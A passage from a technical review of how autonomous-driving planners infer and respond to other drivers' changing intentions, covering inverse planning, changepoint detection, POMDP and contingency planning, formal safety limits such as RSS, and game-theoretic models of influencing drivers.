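Sixteen people watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through a small maze towards one of three marked goals. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 clips, the changing-goal model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for the fixed-goal model, 0.93 for the subgoal model and 0.96 for the last-move rule.

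The correlations for the changing-goal model and the last-move rule are almost equal, but the two differ in some trials. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. If the alien went round the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where its latest move fitted both equally well, because they had noticed that it didn't take the short cut. The last-move rule didn't reproduce this judgment. When the alien then turned towards B after all, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A. Only the changing-goal model matched people's judgments in both cases. Similarly, when a driver has room to close up and doesn't, that is evidence that she is yielding, and a planner has to keep track of it.

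In a second experiment, also with 16 people, participants saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The fixed-goal model's score fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal model scored 0.95. The best-fitting $\gamma$ rose from 0.25 to 0.65, so people were more willing to infer a change of goal in hindsight, though Baker and colleagues suggest that the task itself may have encouraged this. These results are decent evidence that allowing for changed goals is a natural way to interpret behaviour, but they come from people watching dots in mazes and don't measure how often drivers change their goals.

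In the third experiment, 23 participants saw an alien take the same detour on several trips and then predicted its route from a new starting point. The subgoal model's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.96, and the changing-goal model's at only 0.54. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes in future. A switching filter in a car can make the same mistake. A driver who slows for a junction, lets a van out and speeds up again may have carried out one plan with three stages, but a filter whose only states are "yield" and "not yield" will register erratic changes of intention.

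### Reading a stopped car

Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, brought inverse planning to traffic in a system named IGP2. For every nearby vehicle it lists possible goals, such as each exit from a junction, and computes two plans per goal. One is the best route from the place where the car first saw the vehicle. The other follows what the vehicle has done so far and continues from there as well as possible. If the rewards of the two are $\hat r$ and $\bar r$, the likelihood of the goal is

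$$L = \exp\left(\beta(\bar r - \hat r)\right)$$

The reward accounts for travel time, smoothness and distance to the car ahead. If a driver has behaved optimally for one goal, no reward is lost and $L$ for that goal is 1. If the same behaviour would lose two units of reward for a second goal, then with $\beta = 1$, the value used in the experiments, $L$ for the second goal is $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. With equal priors, the probabilities of the two goals are 0.88 and 0.12.

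In one of the four test scenes, the automated car has to turn right and merge into a queue at a traffic light. A vehicle comes up behind the queue and stops short, leaving a gap. A driver heading straight for any of the exits would have no reason to stop there. When the vehicle's speed reaches zero, IGP2 adds stopping at that exact spot to its list of possible goals, and treats this goal as a sign that the driver is letting the automated car in. According to Brewitt (2020), a plainer account with the same title, the system at first assigns a higher probability to the driver waiting to turn across an oncoming car, but the probability of "letting us merge" rises the longer the vehicle stays put.

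IGP2 completed this scene in 10.83 seconds on average over 100 variations, compared with 16.78 for a conservative planner that always gave way. A planner that assumed every vehicle would keep its current speed took 12.83 seconds. It predicted that a stopped car would stay stopped, which was enough for it to enter the gap. About four of the six seconds saved therefore didn't require inferring any driver's intentions. A simulated detector also helped IGP2 in these tests by giving it each vehicle's current manoeuvre with 90% confidence.

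IGP2 has no switching term. The likelihood covers everything the other vehicle has done since the car first detected it, so old evidence is never discarded. The system handles change by editing the list of goals, which works only after the driver has acted. Once the stopped vehicle moves off, "stop here" is no longer possible and is removed from the list.

Albrecht and colleagues tested something close to a change of mind. In modified versions of two scenes, the other vehicle slowed down as before, then suddenly accelerated straight on. A variant of IGP2 that used only its most likely prediction collided in 2–3% of runs, and in every case the other vehicle ran into the automated car. The full system, which also accounts for less likely goals, had no collisions. In the unmodified merge, the variant had been 0.43 seconds faster than the full system.

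### Finding the moment of change

A planner can also use a driver's recent history to work out when her behaviour changed. Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues did this with Bayesian changepoint detection in *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction* (2015). In 2017, Galceran and colleagues published a longer version that included tests on a real car.

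They describe each driver as running one of a few hand-written policies: follow the lane, change left or right, or, at a junction, turn, go straight on or yield. The system keeps the last 30 seconds of each vehicle's motion and looks for the most probable way to cut it into segments, each with one policy. It scores a policy $\pi$ on a segment from time $s$ to time $t$ by

$$\log L(s,t,\pi) \approx \log p(z_{s+1:t} \mid \pi, \hat\theta) - \tfrac12 k_\pi \log(t-s)$$

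where $z$ is the observed motion, $\hat\theta$ the best-fitting settings for that policy and $k_\pi$ the number of settings. The last term penalises policies that fit well only because they have many settings to adjust. To get the first term, the system simulates the policy and measures how far the vehicle strayed from the simulated path. It then judges the driver's current policy on the latest segment alone.

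This method discounts old observations differently from the switching filter. In the worked example, with a 5% chance of a change at each step, the most probable history after two contrary observations is still that the driver has been yielding throughout. After the third, the detector places a change after the fifth observation, discards everything before that point, and uses only the last three observations. Her estimated probability of yielding drops from 0.985 to 0.015 in one step. The switching filter had already reached 0.43 one observation earlier, because it sums over all possible histories instead of picking the most probable one.

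A constant $\varepsilon$ makes a change equally likely at every moment. The changepoint detection used by Galceran and colleagues improves on this by making the chance of a change depend on how long the current segment has lasted, with a minimum length. This fits the fact that a driver who began a lane change a moment ago is unlikely to have dropped it already, but it also means the detector can't detect a reversal that happens sooner than the minimum length allows.

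The test of these predictions used 67 trajectories that the car's sensors had recorded in about three and a half hours of tracking: 18 vehicles keeping their lane, 20 changing lane and 29 at a four-way stop. Given half of a trajectory, the system identified the right policy with over 85% accuracy and precision. It did poorly with less than 30%, which matters because a merge is often decided early. The test also scored each prediction by the lane where the vehicle ended up, so it provides little evidence of whether the system can detect a driver who starts to yield and then changes their mind.

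Galceran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect past changes of policy but can't anticipate future ones. When the planner simulates the next ten seconds, each vehicle keeps the policy it starts with, except that a finished lane change becomes lane-keeping. The switching filter, by contrast, uses the same $\varepsilon$ to infer past changes and to predict future ones.

### Inferring whether a driver will yield

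A planner can misjudge another driver's intention if it relies only on slowing down, the most obvious sign of yielding. *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) simulated a left turn across the path of an oncoming car that either drove straight on or slowed to yield. The system learned an average path for each manoeuvre, and the spread around it, from example trajectories of people steering a simulated car. It then compared a series of the oncoming car's recent positions with these paths and identified the manoeuvre correctly 96% of the time.

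One of the rival planners turned as soon as the oncoming car braked harder than a set threshold. It avoided a collision in only 82.1% of 1,000 trials, because drivers who were going straight on sometimes slowed briefly. The planner with the learned paths had no collisions and took 8.64 seconds, against 8.87 for the threshold planner. A more cautious planner, which always treated the two manoeuvres as equally likely, also avoided every collision but took 9.60 seconds, so recognising intentions saved about a second. The oncoming car followed one of two rehearsed manoeuvres, so the trials don't show how the recogniser handles a driver who starts to yield and then goes.

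More recent work takes on the lane change directly. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, estimate whether the driver behind a gap will yield or pass. They use her distance, speed and acceleration relative to the automated car, plus an angle that is meant to capture how much she cares about others. In psychology this angle, social value orientation, is a stable personality trait. Here it is

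$$\varphi = \arctan\frac{\Delta U_j}{\Delta U_i}$$

where $\Delta U_i$ and $\Delta U_j$ are the distances that she and the automated car have just travelled. If she is doing 42 metres per second and the car 30, the angle is 36 degrees, and if she slows to match the car it is 45. That is a measure of relative speed under another name. The model then multiplies its probability by that of relative speed, as if the two were independent, and so counts much the same evidence twice.

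The model has no switching term because it keeps no memory of earlier observations. It estimates the driver's intention at each moment from the same prior, as the switching filter does at $\varepsilon = 50\%$. In the worked example, it would give yielding a probability of 0.8 after every favourable observation and 0.2 after every contrary one. It can therefore respond immediately to a change of mind, but it can't build up confidence from a run of weak signs.

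The training data contain only 36 conflicts from recordings of a Californian motorway, 16 of which ended with the driver yielding. Wang and colleagues labelled the conflicts partly by who went first and partly by the angle, which is also one of the model's inputs. Each conflict supplies 61 frames, a tenth of a second apart, and each frame counts as a sample. Because the labels depend partly on the outcome, a driver who closed the gap for two seconds and then gave way is labelled "yielding" from the first frame. The labels therefore don't record the changes of mind that a planner most needs to recognise.

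In simulation, feeding the estimate to a lane-change policy trained by reinforcement learning cut collisions from 16.74% to 7.52% of 5,000 runs. That is a large relative improvement, but a car that crashes in about one of every 13 lane changes is still far too dangerous to use. The simulated drivers followed IDM and MOBIL, the formulas from the trait experiments, which don't model an intention to yield. The result therefore suggests that the extra inputs helped the policy learn, but can't show that the inferred intentions were correct.

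### When the car's own action causes the switch

Drivers often change their minds because of the automated car. Galceran and colleagues give the example of a driver who is about to overtake but reconsiders when a car behind suddenly pulls out to pass.

Their own model covers only part of this. Its policies respond to other traffic, so a simulated driver will brake if the automated car moves in ahead of her, but nothing the car does can make her switch to a different policy. Huang and colleagues make the chance of switching depend on conditions such as the other vehicle's position. A change of manoeuvre can then become more likely near a junction, but the conditions cover only the other vehicle's state, not what the automated car has just done.

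The planner accounts for the automated car's influence on the driver by making the switching probabilities depend on the car's action $u$. Suppose a driver who isn't yielding has a 2% chance per step of starting to yield while the automated car stays on the ramp, and a 20% chance if it edges towards her lane. A yielding driver has a 5% chance per step of stopping, whatever the car does. If the estimated probability that she is yielding is now 0.30, the predicted probability after five steps is still 0.30 if the car waits, but 0.68 if it edges over. The planner can therefore favour edging over because it makes her more likely to yield, apart from anything it reveals about her intention.

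The same assumption also affects how the planner updates on evidence. If the driver then drops back slightly, which is four times as likely if she is yielding, the planner's belief that she is yielding reaches 0.75 after one step of edging over, but only 0.63 after one step of waiting. If the 20% is wrong, the planner will be overconfident just when it has moved into her way. Some drivers close the gap when a car edges over, so the 20% should probably vary with the driver's traits too.

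The automated car's action also affects what the other driver's movements indicate about her intention. If she brakes while the car is still on the ramp, she has probably chosen to make room. If she brakes when its front wheel is over the line, she may only be avoiding a crash. The likelihood in the weighting step therefore has to be $P(o \mid m, u)$, which accounts for the braking that anyone would do in that position. Otherwise the car can push in, force her to brake, and mistakenly classify her as cooperative.

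### Intentions missing from the list

All these methods choose from a list of intentions specified in advance. Normalising makes the probabilities add up to 1 even if none of the listed intentions fits. Suppose the lane driver is slowing because she is looking for a house number. Her motion is unlikely for a driver who is yielding, with a likelihood of 0.002, and even less likely for one who isn't, at 0.0005. The ratio is four to one, so if the filter started with equal probabilities, it now gives an 80% chance that she is yielding. It would give the same 80% for a driver who was clearly making room, if her likelihoods were much higher but in the same ratio.

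If all the weights are small before normalising, none of the listed intentions explains the observed motion well, but normalising discards that information. A simple remedy is to add an intention labelled "something else" that assigns the same low likelihood to any motion. In this example, that likelihood is 0.01 and the prior for "something else" is 5%, with the rest of the prior split evenly among the other intentions. After one poorly explained observation, yielding has a probability of 0.56 and "something else" has 0.30. After a second, ignoring switching, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.71. Without the extra intention, yielding would have reached 0.94.

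Galceran and colleagues built a test to detect abnormal behavior. It checks whether any policy fits the segments of a vehicle's recent history well, and whether the best-fitting policy keeps changing with none dominant. The system combines these checks into one score and flags the vehicle if that score is less than half the lowest score among previously recorded normal trajectories. In a small trial, it flagged two bicycles that crossed a junction from the pavement and a bus that took a very wide turn, and it did not flag three cars. The cars came from the same junction recordings used to set the threshold, so they could not have been flagged. The three correct alarms are encouraging but limited evidence that the test works.

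The second warning sign can give a false alarm when a driver changes her intention. If she wavers between yielding and going, the test classifies her history as abnormal, even though both intentions are on the list.

A planner that detects an unknown intention must still decide how to respond. Galceran and colleagues simulate a flagged vehicle with one basic policy that considers only the vehicle's current state and nearby obstacles. They had not yet made their own car respond, for example by slowing down. Brewitt lists detecting unrecognised goals as future work for IGP2. Until IGP2 can do this, it will treat a driver who has stopped behind a gap to read a message as one who is letting it in.

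## Choosing a manoeuvre while intentions are uncertain

The filters in the previous section can give a planner a probability, such as a 70% chance that the lane driver will yield. The planner still has to use that probability to choose between braking, waiting and moving in. *Intention-Aware Motion Planning* (Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues, 2013) set out a method for making this choice, and later work applied it to road junctions.

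The method starts from a short list of intentions, such as the four places a pedestrian might be walking to. For each intention, engineers build a motion model that predicts how a person with that intention would move from the current position. They can write the model by hand, or compute it by finding the best route to the goal and adding random error. In the models for the pedestrian tests, the goal attracts the pedestrian and the vehicle repels him. The planner then combines the models into one decision problem, in which the main unknown is which model applies.

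### Why it helps that positions are visible

The combined model is a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), a POMDP in which the sensors measure part of the state (positions and speeds) but not the rest (the intention).

Separating the two makes the problem much smaller. An ordinary POMDP solver works with beliefs that assign a probability to every combination of the car's state, the other person's state and the intention. If there are $|X|$, $|Y|$ and $|\Theta|$ possibilities for these, a belief consists of

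$$|X|\,|Y|\,|\Theta| - 1$$

independent numbers. With 1,000 possible states for the car, 1,000 for a pedestrian and four intentions, that is almost four million. But if the sensors measure both positions accurately, only the intention needs a probability, and three numbers are enough. The solver then handles a million small problems, one for each pair of positions, instead of a single problem in four million dimensions. The saving shrinks as more of the state becomes hard to measure.

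The solution is a table. For each pair of positions $(x, y)$ it holds several lists of scores, with one score per intention, and each list belongs to an action. The value of a belief $b$ is

$$V(x,y,b) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma(x,y)} \sum_{\theta} \alpha(\theta)\, b(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ is a list of scores, $\Gamma(x,y)$ is the set of lists for those positions and $\theta$ is an intention. In the merge example, the list for moving in would be 1 if the lane driver yields and −20 if she doesn't, and the list for giving up would be 0 and 0. At a 70% chance of yielding, moving in scores 0.7 − 6 = −5.3, so the car gives up. A full solution also has lists for waiting and edging forward, whose scores include what the car could do after seeing more.

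Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compute this table before the drive. On the road, the car looks up the positions, takes the action with the highest score and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Their model holds each person's intention fixed for the whole encounter, so the update has no term for changes in intention. They note that adding a rule for how intentions change would remove this restriction.

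### What hedging is worth

To measure the benefit, they compared the MOMDP planner with one that kept the same belief but acted as if the most likely goal were certain. Each planner drove past a simulated pedestrian 4,500 times in each setting. Coming within a set distance of the pedestrian counted as an accident.

| Setting | Random variation | Accidents, acting on the likeliest goal | Accidents, MOMDP |
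|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | None | 4.8% | 0% |
| Zebra crossing | High | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Open space | None | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| Lane without a crossing | Medium | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Narrow lane between buildings | High | 4.0% | 3.2% |

The zebra crossing example shows where the advantage comes from. A pedestrian walking along the pavement may continue straight on or turn to cross, and the two paths are the same for the first five seconds. At that point, the planner that acts on the most likely goal gives the two goals almost equal probability. If "straight on" is slightly more likely, it holds its speed, and when the pedestrian turns a second later, the car can neither stop nor get past in time. The MOMDP planner accelerates at five seconds, while the pedestrian's goal is still uncertain, and the car is clear of the crossing whichever way he goes. In the lane without a crossing, it instead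 drops back behind the pedestrian in case he steps out.

Random variation in how people move removes most of this advantage. The rewards were tuned so that both planners took about the same time, but in the narrow lane with high variation the MOMDP planner still took 21.9 seconds, compared with 18.4 for the other planner. Hedging therefore helps only modestly unless people move predictably once they have a goal.

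A third planner stopped the car whenever a pedestrian was close and kept it stopped for as long as the pedestrian stayed at the kerb.

The paper also models a junction, based on a near miss between two automated cars in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a robot race on mock city streets. The other driver is distracted, oblivious, impatient or opportunistic. Impatient and opportunistic drivers both speed up when the automated car slows, but an opportunistic driver will stop to avoid a crash and an impatient one never stops. The paper calls these four behaviours intentions, although they last for the whole encounter and so are closer to traits. In 10,000 simulations per setting, the MOMDP planner did almost as well as a planner that knew the driver's type, and planners that assumed the wrong type usually did badly. The simulations did not include drivers who fit none of the four types.

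### Searching for a plan during the drive

In *Towards autonomous navigation of unsignalized intersections under uncertainty of human driver intent* (2015), Sezer, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues applied the MOMDP to merging at a T-junction, using a new model of how drivers behave there. Their planner was less likely to have an accident than one based on time to merge, and it got through the junction sooner. They also ran it on a real automated car among human drivers. The framework they adopted assumes that intentions are fixed.

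A table computed in advance must cover every road layout and every number of people. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues handled three pedestrians around a golf cart by running a separate controller for each and following the most cautious one. In *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) planned for the six nearest pedestrians jointly by searching for a new plan three times a second as the cart drove.

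Searching this fast requires leaving out most possible futures. A complete search tree branches on every action and observation, so with $|A|$ actions, $|Z|$ observations and $H$ steps it has on the order of $|A|^H|Z|^H$ nodes. Bai and colleagues' cart distinguishes about $10^{31}$ observations. Their search method, DESPOT, draws $K$ random scenarios, each of which fixes the pedestrians' goals and all later chance events, and keeps only the branches that occur in at least one scenario. This leaves about $|A|^H K$ nodes. With three actions, two steps and 100 observations, a complete tree has 90,000 end points, while a DESPOT tree built from 50 scenarios has at most 450.

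A planner needs to look ahead when intentions are uncertain. Suppose a pedestrian has a 51% chance of staying on the pavement and a 49% chance of crossing. A planner that acts only on the likelier case accelerates to pass him. If he then turns towards the road, crossing becomes the likelier case, but the car is already going too fast to stop. In a campus test, a pedestrian slowed down to make a phone call. The self-driving cart kept slowing even after "standing still" had become his likeliest intention, and it passed him only once the estimate was more certain.

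In more than 10,000 simulated trials, the planner had a near-miss rate of 0.43% and finished in 38.6 seconds. A controller that reacted only to the distance of the nearest pedestrian had a near-miss rate of 1.92% and took 48.4 seconds. Bai and colleagues concede that this controller is a weak baseline. The simulated pedestrians were also replayed recordings, so they did not react to the cart.

The search assumes that pedestrians never change goals. To compensate, the belief tracker keeps every goal's probability slightly above zero so that the belief can recover if a pedestrian does change goal, and the planner then replans from the updated belief. This suits a golf cart with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, which can stop in 2.25 metres even at its gentle braking rate of 0.5 m/s². A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 4 m/s² needs 28 metres to stop, so it may detect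 a change of goal too late for replanning to help.

Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017) included "potentially rapid changes in driver behavior" in their planner's search for a way across junctions without traffic lights. According to Hubmann (2021), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, the other cars in their model either hold their speed or accelerate steadily, and switch between the two with a set probability. In simulation, the planner outperformed a fixed-threshold rule on several measures of safety and efficiency. However, a switch between two kinds of motion only roughly represents a driver's change of mind, and Hubmann thinks such simple motion models limited the planner.

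The planner in *Automated Driving in Uncertain Environments* (Hubmann, Schulz and colleagues, 2018) has richer driver models, but it treats each car's route through a junction as unknown and fixed. Its simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model and also brake gently for the automated car if it will reach the crossing point one to five seconds before them. The planner searches eight seconds ahead using the Adaptive Belief Tree method. *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections* (Kollarčík and Hanzálek, 2024) uses the same method for crossing junctions without right of way.

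In one simulated run, an automated car has to turn left at a T-junction while one car approaches from each side. The car from the left may go straight on, which would block the turn, or may turn off. After nine seconds its route is still unclear, and the automated car slows slightly so that it can still either stop or go. At twelve seconds the route is clear enough, and the automated car pulls out ahead of the remaining car. A planner that had to avoid both routes at once couldn't do this, and one given the route in advance did only slightly better than the planner tested. The run illustrates the mechanism well but gives little evidence of how often the planner succeeds.

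Hubmann's thesis extends the method to merging into a dense lane, much like the merge in this report. The hidden variable is whether each driver would yield, which stays fixed. To estimate when a willing driver gives way, he trained a classifier on recorded lane changes. It was right in 84.3% of test cases, but 74% of the data points showed a driver yielding, so always answering "yields" would score about 74% on a similar mix. In a simulated run with four cars in the lane, the automated car drew level with one gap, but the driver behind that gap didn't slow. The car dropped back to the next gap and merged when the driver behind it braked. The simulator controlled the other cars with different rules from those in the planner, which makes this a fairer test than many.

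Letting intentions switch would add little computing time to these planners. They already simulate random noise in each driver's acceleration, and switching would need one more random draw per step. Designers probably held intentions fixed because they had no good estimate of the switching probability.

### Committing only to the first stretch

A simpler alternative to a full POMDP search is a contingency plan. The car commits to a first stretch that suits every intention on the list and prepares a separate continuation for each one. In optimisation form, the planner chooses controls $u_\theta$ for each intention $\theta$ to minimise the average cost:

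$$\min \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, J_\theta(u_\theta) \quad \text{with} \quad u_{\theta,t} = c_t \;\text{ for every } \theta \text{ and every } t < t_b$$

Here $J_\theta$ is the cost if the intention is $\theta$, $c_t$ are the shared controls, and $t_b$ is the branching time, when the intention is expected to become known. If $t_b$ is only one step away, the planner makes the same optimistic assumption as QMDP. If $t_b$ lies beyond the planning horizon, a single plan must suit every intention.

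The merge example shows when a car should wait. If there is a 90% chance that the lane driver yields, moving in at once is worth −1.1, as before, so a car that must decide now gives up the merge.

A contingency plan has the car hold its speed beside the gap for one step, which lowers the plan's value by 0.1, and then move in or brake. In the filter example, the other driver drops back in 80% of observations if she is yielding and 20% if she isn't. At those rates, there is a 74% chance that she drops back. If she does, the probability that she is yielding rises to 0.973 and moving in is worth 0.43. If she doesn't, the car brakes. The plan is therefore worth 0.74 × 0.43 − 0.1, or 0.22. If the ramp leaves room for a second observation, the best plan is to wait again if she drops back the first time, which raises the value to 0.32.

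These figures assume that her intention is fixed. Those in the table include a 5% chance that her intention switches before each observation, but don't account for any change after the car starts to move in.

| Cost of each step of waiting | Value of deciding now | Value of waiting, fixed intention | Value of waiting, 5% switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.06 |

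Waiting is less valuable when the driver's intention can change, because what the car learns may soon be out of date. With the lower penalty for waiting, the car should wait whether or not the intention can change, but a planner that assumes a fixed intention overstates the benefit of waiting threefold. With the higher penalty, that planner waits when it should give up.

Waiting is also pointless when the evidence can't change the decision. If the driver will yield with probability 0.99, moving in at once is worth 0.79. One contrary observation would lower the probability only to 0.96, still above the 95% threshold, so the car would move in anyway and would have lost 0.1 by waiting.

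The length of road ahead limits how long the car can delay choosing between the two continuations. On the 150-metre ramp, a car travelling at 5 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² needs about 4 metres to stop, so it can wait until it is almost at the end. At 25 m/s it needs 104 metres, so it has to choose within the first two seconds.

### Recent contingency planners

*Decision-Time Postponing Motion Planning for Combinatorial Uncertain Maneuvering* (Taş, Hauser and Stiller, 2020) describes a planner that postpones the choice of manoeuvre in this way only when its predictions are very uncertain. Newer designs differ mainly in where the branches come from. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, distinguishes passive planners, which build the branches from supplied forecasts, from active planners, which model other drivers' responses as depending on what the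 car does. A passive planner can prepare for the driver in the target lane to yield or to close up, but it can't account for the car making yielding more likely by edging over.

*CoPlanner* generates the branches with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into plausible trajectories for all the vehicles together. It first produces several short opening segments and discards the unsafe ones, triggering emergency braking if none is left. It then keeps each remaining segment fixed, generates many continuations from it, and rates each candidate plan by its average score over those continuations. On the nuPlan benchmark, it outperformed earlier planners with both replayed traffic and simulated cars that react. However, the average can leave out rare responses. With ten continuations, a reaction with a 5% chance is missing 60% of the time.

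With several drivers, a single branching time is awkward because their intentions become clear at different moments. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives each source of uncertainty its own branching time. The plan splits for an agent as soon as that agent's intention is clear, while continuations that differ only in the other agent's intention still share a common plan. The planner also treats the other agents as players in a game, who each choose a best response to the robot given their own goals.

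In 100 randomised simulations with three agents, the success rate rose from 66% with one branching time to 94% with several. The average computing time per update fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds, because the solver works on the combinations of intentions in parallel. But a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 7 metres in that time. Each additional agent also multiplies the number of combinations, so five drivers with three possible intentions each would give 243.

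Each combination in this model assigns one intention to each agent for the entire plan. Changing intentions would be much harder to include here than in a sampling search, because every sequence of intentions would need its own continuation, and two possible intentions over ten steps make 1,024 sequences. Contingency planners therefore replan frequently to handle changes in intention.

### Limits on behaviour instead of intentions

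All these planners depend on a list of intentions and on probabilities that may be wrong. Formal safety methods use neither. They set limits on what another driver could do and permit only manoeuvres that remain safe within those limits.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, expresses rules such as "do not cut in recklessly" as formulas. Its minimum distance between two cars in the same lane is

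$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars and $\rho$ is the rear driver's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ until its driver responds, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. What either driver intends plays no part.

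Reachability analysis goes further and computes every position that another vehicle could reach at each moment, given limits on its acceleration. A plan is safe if the self-driving car is never in a position that the other vehicle could reach at that moment. A driver who slows to look for a house number, the case in which the intention filter failed, needs no special treatment because slowing is within the limits.

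These methods address a weakness of POMDP planners, which maximise average reward. Because the penalty for a crash is large but finite, a planner can choose a manoeuvre that risks a crash if the probability is small enough and the manoeuvre saves enough time. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues see engineers' ability to trade accident rate against delay by adjusting the rewards as a practical advantage, but a regulator may disagree.

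Critics say formal limits make a car freeze in dense traffic. In Hubmann's words, a planner that avoids every possible manoeuvre of the other cars can end in "very conservative behavior or even standstill". In the merge, suppose the queue moves at 5 metres per second, with cars 4.5 metres long and gaps of 9.5 metres, which the normal driver in the earlier trait table would keep. If each car can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², then after three seconds its front bumper could be anywhere from 1.6 to 24 metres further on. The front bumpers are only 14 metres apart, so these ranges overlap and leave no position in the lane that is certain to be free.

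RSS is less strict but leads to much the same result. With a response time of 1 second, $a$ = 2, $b_{\min}$ = 4 and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s², the minimum distance at this speed is 10.6 metres. The automated car needs that distance both ahead and behind, plus its own length, for a total gap of about 26 metres.

The result depends on the settings. If $\rho$ is half a second, $a$ is 1 m/s² and $b_{\min}$ is 6 m/s², the required gap falls to about 12 metres, less than the 14 metres that a timid driver leaves. But these values assume that the driver behind responds within half a second and brakes hard, which many people wouldn't do. The settings are therefore also a model of the driver, but they describe limits on the driver's behaviour instead of the driver's aims.

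A better reply is that the car doesn't have to prove its entire plan safe in advance. At each step, it only has to check that the next step leaves it a safe way out, such as stopping on the ramp. Formal limits therefore allow it to drive alongside the gap and wait for the driver in the lane to make room. To enter, however, the car still needs a gap of 12 or 26 metres, depending on the settings. Few drivers in a queue will leave 26 metres, so with cautious settings the limits will often keep the car on the ramp.

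### Designs that use both

A planner can combine the two approaches by using drivers' likely intentions while keeping a checked fallback manoeuvre available. The planner in *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Partially Observable Environments* (Taş, 2023) optimises several manoeuvres together, weighted by their probabilities, and requires that a fallback always remains possible. The fallback must satisfy a chance constraint, which keeps the probability of violating a safety condition below a set limit. Taş tested the planner in simulation and in driving experiments.

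*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning*, by Huang and colleagues, puts a similar limit on the risk of the whole plan. The planner rejects any plan that exceeds the limit, whereas a larger penalty for crashes would only make risky plans less attractive. Raising the limit makes the car drive more boldly. But the planner calculates risk from its intention model, so if that model is wrong, the true risk may be above the limit.

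Hubmann uses reachable sets for cars that the automated car can't see. At a junction with a blocked view, a planner that assumes the worst prepares to stop until the view is clear. Hubmann's planner represents all the cars that might be hidden in a lane as a single "phantom" vehicle of unlimited length, moving at a set maximum speed. The phantom marks the part of the lane that hidden cars could reach in the worst case, and the planner estimates the probability that any are there. It also simulates how much more of the lane will come into view as the car moves forward, so the car can approach with one plan for crossing and another for stopping.

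*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a car that switches controllers during a manoeuvre. The controllers use model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short plan and carries out only the beginning. In a simulated ramp merge, once the car's belief about the other driver has settled, it follows a plan with branches for her possible reactions, which lets it keep its desired speed. Close to the merge point, where it is only slightly ahead of her, it switches to a robust controller to ensure safety. This order suits changing intentions because the car has the least time to replan if she changes her mind late.

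## Influencing drivers and finding out what they intend

To work out whether edging over would persuade the driver in the next lane to make room, a planner needs a model that predicts her likely reaction to each plan it considers. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presented an early planner of this kind. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combined that planner with probing, in which the car moves partly to find out how a driver will react.

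### The driver as a follower

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) starts from a two-player game in which the car and the driver each try to maximise a reward without knowing the other's reward function. At the time, no known method could solve such a game with continuously varying speeds and positions. Sadigh also doubts that a solution would describe real drivers, because people don't work out game-theoretic equilibria in everyday tasks.

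The thesis therefore simplifies the game. Before the drive, inverse reinforcement learning estimates the driver's reward from demonstrations in a driving simulator. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. During the drive, the planner uses model predictive control. It assumes that the driver knows each short plan in advance and chooses her best reply:

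$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

Here $x_0$ is the current position and speed of both cars, $u_R$ is the automated car's plan, $u_H$ is the driver's sequence of actions and $R_H$ is her total reward. The car then picks the plan that turns out best for its own reward $R_R$ once she has replied:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\left(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\right)$$

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. In this model, the driver knows the car's plan in advance and never tries to influence the car. Sadigh justifies the advance knowledge by arguing that a driver can guess where the car is heading over a short horizon, but concedes in the thesis that the model would fail against an adversary.

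The planner improves its plan in small steps, so it has to know how a small change in the plan would alter her reply. At her best reply, the slope of her reward is zero, and it must stay zero as the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

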